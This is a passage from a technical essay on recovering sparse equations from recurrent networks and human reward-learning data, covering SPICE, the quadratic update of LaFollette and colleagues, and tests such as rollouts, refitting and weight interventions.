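This equation gives an average of 0.73 for the option it was fitted to, which is nearly right. For the 90% option, it gives 1.32, which is impossible because an average of zeros and ones can't exceed 1. Recordings at several reward probabilities would reveal the error.

### How SPICE gets from choices to equations

SINDy requires the state at each step, but a bandit task provides only choices and rewards. *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses an RNN to supply the missing states. The network has only a few memory variables and learns to predict each choice from earlier choices and rewards. SINDy then fits equations that describe how the memory variables change. A 2025 preprint, *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, develops the method under the name SPICE.

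Daniel Weinhardt, who wrote the software, rebuilds the 2024 network step by step in SPICE's *Implementing Weinhardt et al. (2024)*. The network stores three numbers for each option: a reward value, a choice value (the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of reward) and a learning rate. A fixed equation updates the reward value of the chosen option, and small separate networks, called modules, update all the other numbers.

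| Quantity | Option | What its update can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Chosen | Itself, the reward and the reward value |
| Reward value | Chosen | Fixed equation, Q + α(r − Q) |
| Reward value | Not chosen | Itself |
| Choice value | Chosen | Itself |
| Choice value | Not chosen | Itself |

The network scores each option with a weighted sum of the option's reward value and choice value. Every module also receives eight trainable numbers specific to each participant, so the same network can represent people who learn differently.

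After training, the program runs the network on the data, records each module's state and inputs, and fits a sparse equation to each module. In SPICE's *API Reference*, the default library is polynomials up to degree 2 and the default threshold is 0.05. The learning-rate equation therefore has ten candidate terms, and each of the other three has only a constant, x and x². Choice doesn't need its own column because it determines which equation applies. The equations then replace the modules in the network, and the resulting model can predict choices by itself.

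Human choices are noisy, and separate training runs can end with different networks. The workshop paper uses an ensemble of networks to make training converge reliably. López and colleagues instead form ensembles by repeating the regression, which alone would not help here if the network had learned the wrong memory variables.

The choice also depends on the learner's values, so it is an input with feedback. The random reward that follows adds variation that the values do not predict.

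### Reading a fitted equation

In SPICE's *Discovering the Rescorla-Wagner Model*, Weinhardt simulates a learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3 for 100 sessions of 100 trials. This simpler network has one value per option and no built-in equation for the update. The equation for the chosen option is

V ← −0.411 + 0.682V + 0.887r

The true rule is Q ← 0.7Q + 0.3r. The fitted coefficient on the value, 0.682, is close to 0.7, but the coefficient on reward, 0.887, is about three times 0.3. Choices depend on β and Q only through their product, and this network has no separate β, so it learned a value V that is about three times Q. Dividing 0.887 by 3 gives 0.296, which is close to 0.3. Choices alone therefore determine the learning rate here, but not the scale of the value.

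The constant also comes from the choice of units. The network updates only the chosen option, so the constant lowers only that option's value on any given trial. Its total effect on an option approaches −0.411/0.318 = −1.29 as the learner keeps choosing that option. Weinhardt explains that one could leave out the constant because it applies equally to both options, but its effects cancel only once the learner has chosen both several times. If the learner has chosen one option five times and the other never, leaving out the constant raises the difference in value by 1.1, enough to turn an even choice into a 75% preference.

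The fitted equation correctly has no rV term, because the simulated learner has a single learning rate. If the learner had different rates for rewarded and unrewarded trials, the coefficient of rV would be the difference between them. Rescaling V would not change this coefficient, because V appears on both sides of the equation. With a threshold of 0.05, the fit should keep the term if the rates differ by 0.2 but drop it if they differ by 0.04.

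### What polynomials leave out

The modules are gated recurrent units (GRUs), like the flip-flop networks of Smith and colleagues. SPICE's design guidelines report that the network matches an ordinary GRU when it is trained without the equations. Full training adds a penalty that pushes the modules towards polynomial updates, which typically lowers accuracy by 2–3%. The guidelines attribute this drop mainly to gates that switch between almost fully open and almost fully closed, since a polynomial cannot reproduce a sudden step.

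The network here is only a tool for describing a person, so it is legitimate to change it to suit the equation as long as its predictions stay good, judged against the accuracy of the unconstrained network.

The guidelines also include a test that would work for any RNN. The analyst trains the network without the penalty, then fits an ordinary polynomial to each module's updates. An R² above 0.95 means that polynomials suit the module, and one below 0.80 indicates a fundamental mismatch. The guidelines recommend redesigning the network until every module passes, for example by splitting a module that switches between two behaviours into two modules. This makes the equations more accurate, but a network revised until polynomials fit is poor evidence that human learning is polynomial.

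According to the 2025 preprint, SPICE accurately recovered the terms and coefficients of known learning models in simulations. When applied to people's choices in a two-armed bandit task, it produced new equations that outperformed existing models. The equations differed in structure between participants with and without depression. For example, the equations for those with depression lacked a nonlinear exploration term that regulates how flexibly people behave. Claiming that a mechanism is missing is stronger than claiming that learning rates differ, but it also depends more on the threshold, which could have removed a weak term.

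### Asking people for their expectations

A network is unnecessary if participants report the value directly. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine inspecting phones in a factory. On each of 100 trials, participants saw whether a phone worked and then reported the probability that the next one would. The true probability drifted slowly in Study 1 (455 participants) and four times as fast in Study 2 (177 participants). The reports did not affect the phones, so the state did not feed back into the input.

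LaFollette and colleagues gave SINDy 26 functions of the reported expectation Q, the outcome r and the trial number t. These included Q², rQ and several terms that fade over the session. The algorithm started with all 26 and, at each step, removed the term whose removal increased the error least. It then worked back from the one-term equation, restoring terms until the next one would improve the fit by less than 5%.

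Study 1 gave

ΔQ = 0.11r − 0.24Q²

and Study 2 gave

ΔQ = 0.10r − 0.17Q²

with R² values of 0.204 and 0.196. The paper prints the next value of Q on the left, but its analysis makes sense only if the left side is the change, ΔQ. In both equations, the outcome is purely additive, and a working phone raises the expectation by about 0.1 wherever it starts. The rQ product was available, but the algorithm did not keep it.

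Because of the Q² term, the estimate in the first equation settles at √(0.11/0.24) = 0.68 when every phone works, and anyone with a higher estimate should lower it even after seeing another working phone. If 10% of phones work, the average expectation should be about 0.21, and if 90% work, it should be about 0.64. The equations therefore predict that people will overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, and people's reports showed this pattern.

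The Rescorla–Wagner model fitted less well, with R² values of 0.144 and 0.174. But that version had one coefficient, which multiplied r − Q, while the quadratic equation had two, so some of the difference may come from weighting r and Q separately rather than from the square.

### How often the product survives

Before fitting data from people, LaFollette and colleagues tested whether SINDy could recover known rules from simulated learners. Each simulation had 100 learners with identical parameters, 100 trials and no noise.

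| True rule | Correct terms recovered | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | 64% | 0.99 |
| Learning rate that fades over time | 99% | 0.99 |
| Different rates for success and failure | 34.8% | 0.982 |

In the last row, 50.3% of simulations returned the rule with one learning rate, which lacks the product term. The rest returned an equation with only Q or only r. LaFollette and colleagues regard these as sensible simplifications because two nearly equal rates are practically the same as one.

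Many of the rates can't have been nearly equal, though. The simulations drew both rates at random between 0 and 1, and about half of all such pairs differ by more than 0.3. Half the simulations lost the product, so the algorithm must have merged some pairs that differed by roughly 0.3 or more. It might well describe the invented learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 as having a single rate. Readers can't detect this problem from the median R² of 0.982.

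The library also contained a disguised duplicate. When r is 0 or 1 and Q lies between them, |r − Q| is exactly r + Q − 2rQ. The update of the invented learner is therefore also

ΔQ = 0.2(r − Q) + 0.1|r − Q|

which has no visible product but gives the same values. An analyst who wants to know whether the effect of reward depends on Q should compare the predicted change for r = 1 and r = 0 at several values of Q, instead of looking for rQ in the list of terms.

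A separate test added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the values. The share of correct equations rose with the number of trials and levelled off at about 50 trials. For the rule with two rates, the test used 0.8 and 0.2, which are easy to tell apart.

### Is the quadratic term real?

LaFollette and colleagues checked the odd prediction directly by comparing reports above and below the stable value. Their regression estimates imply these average changes in Q:

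| Study | Outcome | Below the stable value | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working phone | +0.153 | −0.167 |
| 1 | Defective phone | +0.050 | −0.291 |
| 2 | Working phone | +0.138 | −0.085 |
| 2 | Defective phone | +0.009 | −0.328 |

People whose estimates were above the stable value did lower them after a working phone. The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot explain this, because it always moves Q towards the outcome.

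But the quadratic equation predicts that a defective phone never raises the estimate, because −0.24Q² is never positive. In Study 1, people below the stable value did raise their estimates after a defective phone, by 0.05 on average.

Errors in the reports could produce both results. Someone who moves the slider too high on one trial will probably report a lower number on the next, whatever the phone does. Suppose true expectations stay constant during a trial and vary across the data with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the reports have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Regressing the change on the previous report would then give a slope of −0.2 without any learning. With errors of 0.05, as in the noise test, the slope would be only −0.06.

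A pull towards the middle is another possibility. LaFollette and colleagues suggest that people may hold a persistent prior belief near 0.5. The simplest equation for this would be linear, such as the invented

ΔQ = 0.1(r − Q) + 0.05(0.5 − Q) = 0.025 + 0.1r − 0.15Q

This equation's average expectation is 0.23 when 10% of phones work and 0.77 when 90% do, so it also overestimates low probabilities and underestimates high ones. It would raise a very low estimate even after a defective phone. But the library had no constant column, so SINDy could not have returned this equation.

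The table also casts doubt on leaving the product out of the equation. In Study 1, the difference between a working phone and a defective one is about 0.10 below the stable value and 0.12 above it, which fits an additive effect. In Study 2, the differences are 0.13 and 0.24. The outcome seems to have mattered more when expectations were high, and an equation without a product cannot represent that.

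The quadratic equation has better support from individual fits. When LaFollette and colleagues fitted five models to each participant, it was the best for 68% of people in Study 1 and 64% in Study 2, so the result is not just an effect of combining people with different learning rates. Letting the exponent vary improved the fit for 61% and 78% of participants, respectively, with average exponents of 1.52 and 1.43. SINDy's library included only Q and Q², and both powers are some distance from these averages. The data support an update that weights outcomes and expectations differently and may be nonlinear, but they don't show that the exponent is 2.

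### Eight of nine published datasets

LaFollette and colleagues then inserted the quadratic rule into existing models of nine datasets, including data from bandit tasks and from tasks with two successive choices. They did not run SINDy on these data. They let both coefficients vary between participants and compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is similar to the AIC. Lower scores are again better.

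The quadratic version had a lower BIC than the original model in eight of the nine datasets. The margin ranged from 3 points, in a dataset with a BIC of about 460, to 1,018 points, in one with a BIC of about 63,000. The original model had the lower BIC by 10 points in the remaining dataset, which LaFollette and colleagues describe as a go/no-go task with only 20 participants.

This is useful evidence because the rule came from a different task with different participants. But it only compares fit, since the BIC uses the same data that set the parameters. It also compares the rule only with the learning rule in each original model, not with other rules that could produce a similar bias, such as the pull towards 0.5.

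The choice of rule can also affect a study's other conclusions. One of the datasets came from a study of whether higher stakes make people rely more on planning and less on habit, in a task where planning brings no advantage. The original analysis found no effect of stakes (P = 0.68). With the quadratic rule, LaFollette and colleagues found less planning under high stakes (P = 0.004), as they had expected. The better fit favours their analysis, but the result needs confirmation in new data because it depends on the choice of model.

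### Networks that are readable without an equation

One can also train a network that is simple enough to understand directly, without extracting an equation from it. Training penalizes disentangled RNNs for the information they carry from one trial to the next, so a memory variable stays in use only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Such a network fitted a large set of rats' choices in a two-armed bandit task about as well as the best hand-designed model.

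Disentangled RNNs and SPICE are sparse in different ways. A disentangled RNN is trained to use few variables and few connections between them, but each update can be any function that a small neural network can represent. SPICE fixes the variables beforehand and searches for updates with few terms. A disentangled RNN would therefore fit a sudden switch in behaviour more easily, but the researcher would have to read the update from a graph instead of a formula.

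A more direct approach is to use very few units. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that, across six reward-learning tasks in humans and animals, networks with one to four units often predict choices better than classical cognitive models, and that they match larger networks.

A one-unit network is particularly easy to inspect. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, each trial has one of four possible inputs, because the learner chooses one of two options and either gets a reward or does not. Four curves, each plotting the next state against the current state for one input, therefore describe the whole network without a library of candidate functions or a sparsity threshold.

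The same kind of graph would show how each rule in this section treats reward. For the value of a chosen option, the Rescorla–Wagner model gives two parallel lines, one for reward and one for no reward. The learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 gives lines with slopes of 0.7 and 0.9, and the state-input product accounts for the difference in slope. The quadratic equation gives two curves a constant distance apart because its reward term is additive.

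Graphs become less useful as the number of units grows. With two units, each kind of trial needs its own map of arrows on a plane, and with four, no single picture shows everything. An equation could then be a helpful summary. A tiny network would be a good place to try SINDYc because its activity doesn't need to be compressed first.

### Does the network only return the theory built into it?

SPICE's network contains a value for each option, a prediction error and a tendency to repeat choices. These are the main parts of existing theories of reward learning, so it would be unsurprising if the fitted equations resembled those theories.

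In SPICE's *Working with Hardcoded Equations*, Weinhardt argues for fixing the prediction error. If one module learned the learning rate and another learned how to update the value, both would process the same information and the solution would not be unique. Algebra supports this argument. Any change ΔQ equals α(r − Q) if α is ΔQ/(r − Q), so changing the learning rate can always produce the same result as changing the update. Since researchers already understand the prediction error fairly well, he prefers to fix it and study the learning rate.

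This fixed equation could represent almost any update if the learning rate α were flexible enough, but the network restricts α to values between 0 and 1, so a reward can never lower the value of the chosen option. The equation from Study 1 of LaFollette and colleagues lowers an expectation of 0.9 by 0.084 after a reward, which would require an α of −0.84. If people's hidden values followed that equation, this version of SPICE could not discover it.

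The module for the option that was not chosen is a more serious restriction, because it receives no information about the reward. Consider two invented learners who both update the chosen option with α = 0.3. The first gradually forgets the other option, so its value moves towards 0.5:

Q_other ← 0.7Q_other + 0.15

The second reasons that if one option paid, the other probably would not have:

Q_other ← 0.7Q_other + 0.3(1 − r)

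Let D be the difference Q₁ − Q₂, and suppose both learners choose option 1. For the forgetful learner,

D ← 0.7D + 0.3r − 0.15

and for the inferring learner,

D ← 0.7D + 0.6r − 0.3

The added part is twice as large in the second equation. When the learners choose option 2, the added parts have the opposite signs, but the second is still twice the first. So if both learners start with D = 0, the second learner's D is always twice the first learner's. Choices depend only on βD, so a forgetful learner with β = 6 and an inferring learner with β = 3 have the same choice probabilities on every trial.

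Choice data could not distinguish these two learners, however much was collected. The SPICE network would describe both as forgetful, because its module for the other option does not receive r. A network whose module did receive r could produce either description. A one-unit network would need to represent only D, or a rescaled version of it, and would not favor either description.

Recovery tests do not address this problem if the network can represent the simulated learners. Weinhardt's tutorials simulate learners with a constant learning rate, forgetting and a tendency to repeat choices, all of which the network can represent. A more informative test would simulate a learner that the network cannot represent and check whether the method fits badly, which would be a warning, or fits well but gives misleading equations.

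The 2025 preprint offers a partial answer. Its equations for human data outperformed existing models, so the method can find equations that researchers had not already written down. But a better equation for the chosen variables doesn't show that those are the right variables, and the difference between people with and without depression could be interpreted differently if the network had another architecture.

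Other methods start with fewer assumptions. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) keeps a simple model of how an animal makes each choice but lets a neural network learn how the model's weights change from trial to trial, without assuming a value update. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) gives each part of a learning model its most general form and tests which parts are necessary and sufficient. It questions the assumption, also built into SPICE's architecture, that a few gradually updated variables both summarize past rewards and drive choices.

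Comparing predictions in this way can show that a restriction is wrong, but it cannot distinguish the forgetful learner from the inferring one, because their predictions are identical. Asking participants what they expect from each option could distinguish them. After a reward for option 1, the forgetful learner's expectation for option 2 would move towards 0.5, while the inferring learner's would fall towards 0. Asking these questions during a bandit task would combine the direct reports used by LaFollette and colleagues with the choices used by SPICE.

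## How to test whether the separation is real

Two equations can predict the same data equally well but divide the changes differently between the state and the input, so a good fit is not enough to support a claim about input terms. With a trained RNN, the analyst can measure the one-step error, run the equation forward, try new inputs, refit the equation and change the network itself. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

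### One-step error and rollouts

The one-step error compares the predicted next state with the true one, always starting from the true current state. Even a useless model can have a low one-step error. Suppose a unit follows x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + u(t), where the input u is independent noise at each step. A model that predicts no change, x(t+1) = x(t), explains 98% of the variance in the next state, although it contains neither the leak nor the input. If the analyst scores the change x(t+1) − x(t) instead, the same model explains 0% of the variance.

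A rollout is a harder test because the equation has to continue from its own predictions. The starting state must not contain information about the rest of the trial, so *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) estimates it only from brain activity recorded before stimulation. In an RNN, the starting state can be a fixed projection of the first hidden state, but not the output of an encoder that processes the whole trial.

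Rollout error can be too harsh a test for models of chaotic systems, because tiny errors grow until even an excellent model scores badly. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* and add that the mean squared error may not reveal that a model lacks one of the system's attractors. One of their alternative measures is the share of starting states from which the model's long-run behaviour is wrong. For a flip-flop network, an analyst could start the network and the equation from each state in the same grid and check whether both end at the same corner.

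Rollout error can also be small when the fitted equation is wrong, especially if the input largely determines the state. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −5x + 5u and the fitted equation is dx/dt = −10x + 10u. In both, x follows u. If u = sin(0.1t), the two rollouts soon differ by no more than about 0.01, although the fitted equation doubles both the decay rate and the input coefficient.

A low error also does not rule out invented features, such as an extra variable or fixed point. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models with invented features often reconstructed neural activity better than models without them.

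### New input patterns

A faster input exposes the error in the previous example. With u = sin(10t), the true state oscillates with amplitude 0.45 and the fitted state with amplitude 0.71. Other useful changes are new pulse timings, new combinations of inputs, and switching an input off mid-trial. The first tests should keep x and u within the ranges used for fitting, so that a failure points to the equation's terms and not to extrapolation.

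In *SINDy vs Hard Nonlinearities and Hidden Dynamics*, Raffa Ugolini, Breschi and colleagues (2024) applied SINDy with inputs to a simulated oscillator whose restoring force depends on its past movement through a hidden variable z. One model left out z. Another included z, reconstructed using estimated values for the oscillator's mass, stiffness and damping, and its equation for z contained a false term. In a third, z was reconstructed using the true values, and the equation had the correct terms. The table gives the rollout errors in units of 10⁻⁴ metres.

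| Model | Many sine waves | Rising frequency | One slow sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores z | 2.75 | 3.32 | 10.99 |
| Estimated values, false term | 1.83 | 1.72 | 11.26 |
| True values, correct terms | 2.52 | 3.03 | 8.87 |

The model with the false term was the most accurate on the benchmark's two standard test inputs, so an analyst who chose a model by its error on those inputs would have picked the wrong equation. The correct model was the most accurate only on the slow sine wave, which Raffa Ugolini and colleagues added.

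### Refitting the equation

Refitting tests the terms rather than the predictions. In the resampling method of *Ensemble-SINDy* (2021), a term's inclusion probability is the fraction of fits that keep it. With B fits, the mean and variance of its coefficient ξ are

ξ̄ = (1/B) Σ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾ and σ² = (1/B) Σ (ξ⁽ᵏ⁾ − ξ̄)²

*How Low Can You Go?* (2026) uses this variance to measure how uncertain each coefficient is. *Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, choosing terms by inclusion probability finds the correct model. The proof is about sparse linear regression, so it presumably requires the true function to be a combination of library columns, which is rarely true of a network of tanh units.

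Inclusion probabilities can mislead if two input columns are nearly identical. If half the fits keep u and the other half u², each term has an inclusion probability of 50%. A 60% cut-off then removes both, even though every fit contained one of them. The analyst should therefore also count how many fits contain any input term.

Resampling whole trials is better than resampling single steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. But resampling can't fix a fault that affects all the data. If a controller always sets u = −2x, every resampling can return the same wrong equation, which then looks stable. The analyst should also refit with other thresholds, other numbers of reduced variables and separate sets of inputs. Fitting networks trained from different initial weights instead tests whether the equation describes a common solution to the task or only one network.

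### Changing the network to match the equation

The simplest intervention is to hold the input at its reference value in both the network and the equation and compare the two from many starting states. This removes all the input terms at once. With several inputs, the analyst can hold one constant and let the others vary.

Removing a single additive term requires a change to the weights. Suppose the network follows dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu and the reduced variables are η = Pᵀ(x − x̄), where the columns of P are perpendicular and have length 1. If p₁ is the first column, replacing the input weights B with

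B − p₁p₁ᵀB

stops the input from pushing η₁ directly and leaves its direct push on the other reduced variables unchanged. The analyst then deletes the additive input term from the equation for η₁ and compares the two rollouts.

This comparison is fair only if the fitted term describes the input's direct effect. In the invented decision system from earlier, the input affects x directly through −0.5u and, more strongly, in the opposite direction through the fast variable y, so a fit with x alone gives roughly dx/dt = x − x³ + 0.5u. Without the 0.5u term, this equation predicts that the input will have no effect. But deleting −0.5u from the full system doubles the input's effect, because the input still acts through y. The matching change to the full system therefore has to block both the direct route and the route through y.

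A product term such as ηu often has no weight of its own because it comes from the curvature of the tanh. The analyst can still cancel it by adding a correction to the hidden state at each step. However, this subtracts the same amount from both the network and the equation, so they can disagree only where the equation was already inaccurate. The test therefore amounts to a rollout through unusual states. Changing a weight is a stronger test because it alters the part of the network that the term is supposed to describe.

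Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, carried out a matched intervention with a different kind of model. They trained a 50-unit RNN on a context-dependent decision task and approximated it with a network of eight nodes:

y ≈ Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

Here y is the RNN's activity, x is the activity of the eight nodes, f sets negative values to zero, and the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. If the fit is exact, the RNN's recurrent weights W_rec and the nodes' recurrent weights w_rec satisfy QᵀW_rec Q = w_rec. Changing the connection from node j to node i therefore corresponds to adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W_rec, where q_i is column i of Q.

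The eight-node network explained 96% of the variance in the RNN's activity on test data. Its context nodes inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant signal. Langdon and Engel changed the corresponding connections in the RNN and confirmed the predicted effects on its behaviour. They consider this step critical because a good fit doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

### Comparison models

A claim about input terms also needs at least four models, all fitted to the same data with the same reduced variables. An invented equation shows what each comparison adds:

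dx/dt = x − x³ + u + xu

Suppose the states are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the two are independent.

| Model | Terms available | R² for the rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| No input | Functions of x | 0.38 |
| Additive input only | Functions of x and functions of u | 0.73 |
| Products included | The same, plus products of x and u | 1.00 |
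| Linear with input | x and u | 0.45 |

The rise from 0.38 to 0.73 shows that the input matters, and the rise from 0.73 to 1.00 shows that its effect depends on the state. The gap between the linear model and the model with products shows how much the nonlinear terms add in total. The no-input model also helps detect the error that *BRAID* warns of, mistaking the input's dynamics for the network's own. If the no-input model predicts nearly as well as the others, it may be impossible to separate the input's dynamics from the network's using this data.

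The comparison should use test trials, because enlarging the library cannot worsen an ordinary least-squares fit on the training data. It should also include rollouts under new inputs, because state terms can substitute for an input only while the usual relation between state and input holds.

### How much of the change the input carries

The coefficients in the invented equation are all 1 or −1, so their sizes don't show how much each term contributes. In the data just described, x − x³ has a variance of 0.35, u has 0.33 and xu has 0.25. The two input terms account for 62% of the variance in the rate of change.

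Halving the input's standard deviation leaves the coefficient of u at 1 but cuts the variance of the u term to a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.083. The variance of the xu term also falls to a quarter, and the input's share of the total drops to 29%. The share therefore depends on the network's inputs as well as on the equation.

These percentages add up to 100% only because x and u are independent. In general,

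Var(rate) = Var(state part) + Var(input part) + 2 Cov(state part, input part)

In dx/dt = −5x + 5u with u = sin(0.1t), the state term −5x and the input term 5u nearly cancel, and each has about 2,500 times the variance of dx/dt. A regression on x or u alone explains less than 0.1% of the variance in dx/dt, while a regression on both explains all of it. No single percentage describes the input's share, so the analyst should also report the covariance between the two terms. Choosing states and inputs independently would give a clear percentage, but it would apply to combinations that may never occur during the task.

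The share of variance also doesn't measure how much the task depends on the input. Suppose a decision follows dx/dt = x − x³ + u, starts at 0 and lasts ten time units, with the evidence u constant at 0.02 or −0.02. The evidence has only about 1.5% of the variance of the rate of change, because x − x³ amplifies the small initial push. It still makes every choice correct. Without it, the state stays at 0, or slight noise pushes it to the wrong choice half the time.

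Conversely, a strong input can move the state in directions that the output ignores. Langdon and Engel used changes to their RNN to show that methods based on correlations with task variables are biased towards activity that does not affect behaviour.

The analyst can measure a term's effect on the task by deleting it without refitting, running the equation forward and applying the network's output weights. The result applies only to the term's role in that equation. Refitting after the deletion shows whether other terms could replace it. The two results can differ greatly if the library contains similar columns.

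### InputDSA

InputDSA, the linear method of Huang and colleagues, compares the matrices A and B of two networks separately. It first finds the rotation or reflection C that best aligns their responses to inputs, by minimizing

Σᵢ ‖C A₁ⁱB₁ − A₂ⁱB₂‖²

where AⁱB describes where an input's direct push has taken the state i steps later. It then measures the difference in intrinsic dynamics as ‖C A₁Cᵀ − A₂‖² and the difference in input effects as ‖C B₁ − B₂‖².

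In the simulated test described earlier, with 2 of 20 variables visible, Huang and colleagues also checked how well each method grouped networks with the same state matrix. On a scale where 1 is best, the method without the input scored 0.60, ordinary DMD with control scored 0.68, and the version for partial observation scored 0.94. So including the input also improved the comparison of the networks' own dynamics.

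They then tested inexact inputs by distorting the true input in ten ways, including noise and smoothing, and comparing the resulting distances with the original ones. The correlation between the two sets of distances generally stayed above 0.75, even when the distortion had almost as much variance as the input.

Huang and colleagues also followed RNNs through training on a reaching task and replaced the true input with other task variables. The distances between intrinsic dynamics remained strongly correlated with those obtained using the true input, even when the replacement was random numbers. The distances between input effects were more sensitive to the choice of replacement, though the network's actions combined with position worked well. A plausible comparison of intrinsic dynamics is therefore weak evidence that the analyst used the right input.

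The main application to reinforcement learning used 15 RNNs trained to find the source of a simulated odour plume. The best five succeeded in 20% to 65% of test episodes, and the worst five never succeeded. Input effects were significantly more alike among the best networks than among the worst, but intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups. Inputs also drove more dimensions of the hidden state in the best networks.

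Part of this difference may come from the inputs the networks received. A network that stays in the plume receives different odour signals from one that loses it, and a linear approximation of a nonlinear network depends on which states appear in the data. Feeding the same recorded observations to all ten networks would help show how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves. InputDSA also assumes that inputs are additive, so it could miss a difference in how the networks gate their inputs.

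Huang and colleagues analyzed recordings from rats that judged which side had more clicks, using A and B to measure how far the clicks could move the neural state. This measure fell by a median of 48% after the estimated moment when the rats committed to a choice. B's coefficients depend on the input's units, but the units were the same before and after commitment, so the comparison is reasonable.

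### A recovered state with the wrong dynamics

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the electrical activity of a nerve cell with its voltage V and three hidden "gates", n, m and h, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each gate approaches a voltage-dependent target. For the fast gate m,

dm/dt = (m_∞(V) − m) / τ(V)

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained models on simulated current and voltage and withheld the gates. Afterwards, they fitted a function r that decodes the gates from a model's internal state z and the voltage. The chain rule then gives the rate of change that the model implies for the decoded gates:

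dr/dt = (∂r/∂z) dz/dt + (∂r/∂V) dV/dt

The table shows the R² for m and for its rate of change at the same moments, while the experimenter controlled the voltage.

| Internal variables | m from voltage alone | m from voltage and z | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The R² above 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the voltage alone gives 0.976. The learned state removes 67% to 77% of the squared error left by the voltage, so it contains information about m, but its dynamics are mostly wrong.

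One reason is that m changes quickly. If the decoded value is wrong by e, the true equation evaluated at that value gives a rate that is wrong by −e/τ. With e = 0.01, this error is 0.002 per millisecond in magnitude when τ is 5 milliseconds, and 0.05 per millisecond when τ is 0.2 milliseconds. The rest of the error is the difference between the model's dynamics and the true equation at the decoded state. The two errors can cancel or add up, so models with similar state scores can have very different dynamics.

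Zang and colleagues also ran the same test on the true system, written in two other sets of coordinates. The R² for the rate of change was 0.995 in one and 0.970 in the other, so a model with the right dynamics can pass.

The study also includes a comparison without input, which is rare for sparse equations. Zang and colleagues trained autoencoders that fit sparse equations to delayed measurements, with and without the experimenter's input. With three internal variables, both versions decoded the gates about equally well under new experimental conditions, with R² values of 0.735 with the input and 0.740 without it. For the models' own rates of change under controlled voltage, R² was 0.63 with the input and −0.12 without it, so checking only the decoded gates would have led to the wrong conclusion that the input was unnecessary.

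### Using the RNN's known update rule

An analyst of an RNN doesn't have to decode hidden variables, because the program records every unit and contains the exact update rule. For a fixed projection P, the analyst can calculate both parts of the true rate of change at any state and input:

Own dynamics: Pᵀf(x, u₀)

Input contribution: Pᵀ[f(x, u) − f(x, u₀)]

The fitted equation at u₀ should match the first expression, and the change in its prediction when u₀ becomes u should match the second. Checking both matches tests the separation, which measuring total prediction error does not.

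*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) made a similar check in a simulated zebrafish with known connections. It set the external inputs to zero and measured how sensitive each neuron's predicted next value was to every neuron's current value. It averaged these sensitivities over 11 states, because they nearly vanish where neurons saturate, and compared the averages with the true values.

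The Hodgkin–Huxley result is still a reason for caution when compressing an RNN. The reduced variables can explain nearly all the variance but omit a variable that determines the rates of change, like x₂ in the earlier example dx₁/dt = 10x₂.

A mismatch in the input contribution is not always an error, either. In the decision system with y, for example, the input's immediate and settled effects have opposite signs. The analyst should therefore also compare the responses after the fast variables have settled.

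### Hidden variables and hard nonlinearities

Raffa Ugolini and colleagues measured what happens when the input acts on a missing variable. In their two-tank benchmark, a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one, and only the lower tank's water level is measured. The score is the percentage of variance explained in a rollout, with negative values set to zero.

| Model of the lower tank | Score |
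|---|---|
| SINDYc, polynomials | 73% |
| SINDYc, polynomials and square roots | 53% |
| SINDYc, with the lower tank's rate of change as a second variable | 0% |
| Linear model with inputs and past values | 87% |
| SINDYc, with a simulated upper tank | 93% |
| Neural network with inputs and past values | 95% |

The physical equations for draining contain square roots, but adding square-root terms lowered the score. Past values probably helped the linear model because they contain information about the upper tank. If a linear model with past values beats a SINDYc model fit to an RNN, the analyst should suspect that the reduced variables omit a part of the state through which the input affects the rest.

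The tanks can also overflow, which causes an abrupt change that a polynomial cannot reproduce exactly. But abrupt changes don't always ruin the fit. Another benchmark was a machine that places components on circuit boards and hits mechanical stops at both ends of its movement. With position alone, SINDYc scored 76% and missed the oscillations and the flat stretches at the stops. Adding velocity raised the score to 94%. Two methods designed for systems that switch between modes scored 75% and 83%. For this machine, the missing variable seems to have been a bigger problem than the stops.

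RNNs can have similar abrupt changes. A ReLU unit, for example, switches off completely when its total input becomes negative.

### Outside the fitted region

If the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory is usually enough to determine the equation everywhere, even around attractors the trajectory never visits. Göring and colleagues prove this for noise-free data, except for trajectories along which some combination of the library functions is always zero, such as the limit cycle on η₁² + η₂² = 1 from the oscillation example.

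The guarantee no longer holds if the library lacks a necessary term. Göring and colleagues fitted SINDy to the Duffing oscillator, which has two stable states, and left the cubic term out of the library. The resulting equation was correct only locally. They also trained three flexible neural methods on data from around one stable state. All three failed around the other stable state, and more data from the same region did not help.

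A polynomial fitted to an RNN usually lacks the exact terms. Take a one-unit memory:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

It stores values near 0.96 and −0.96, with a boundary at 0. If δ is the distance from the positive stored value, the cubic that best matches the unit very close to that value is
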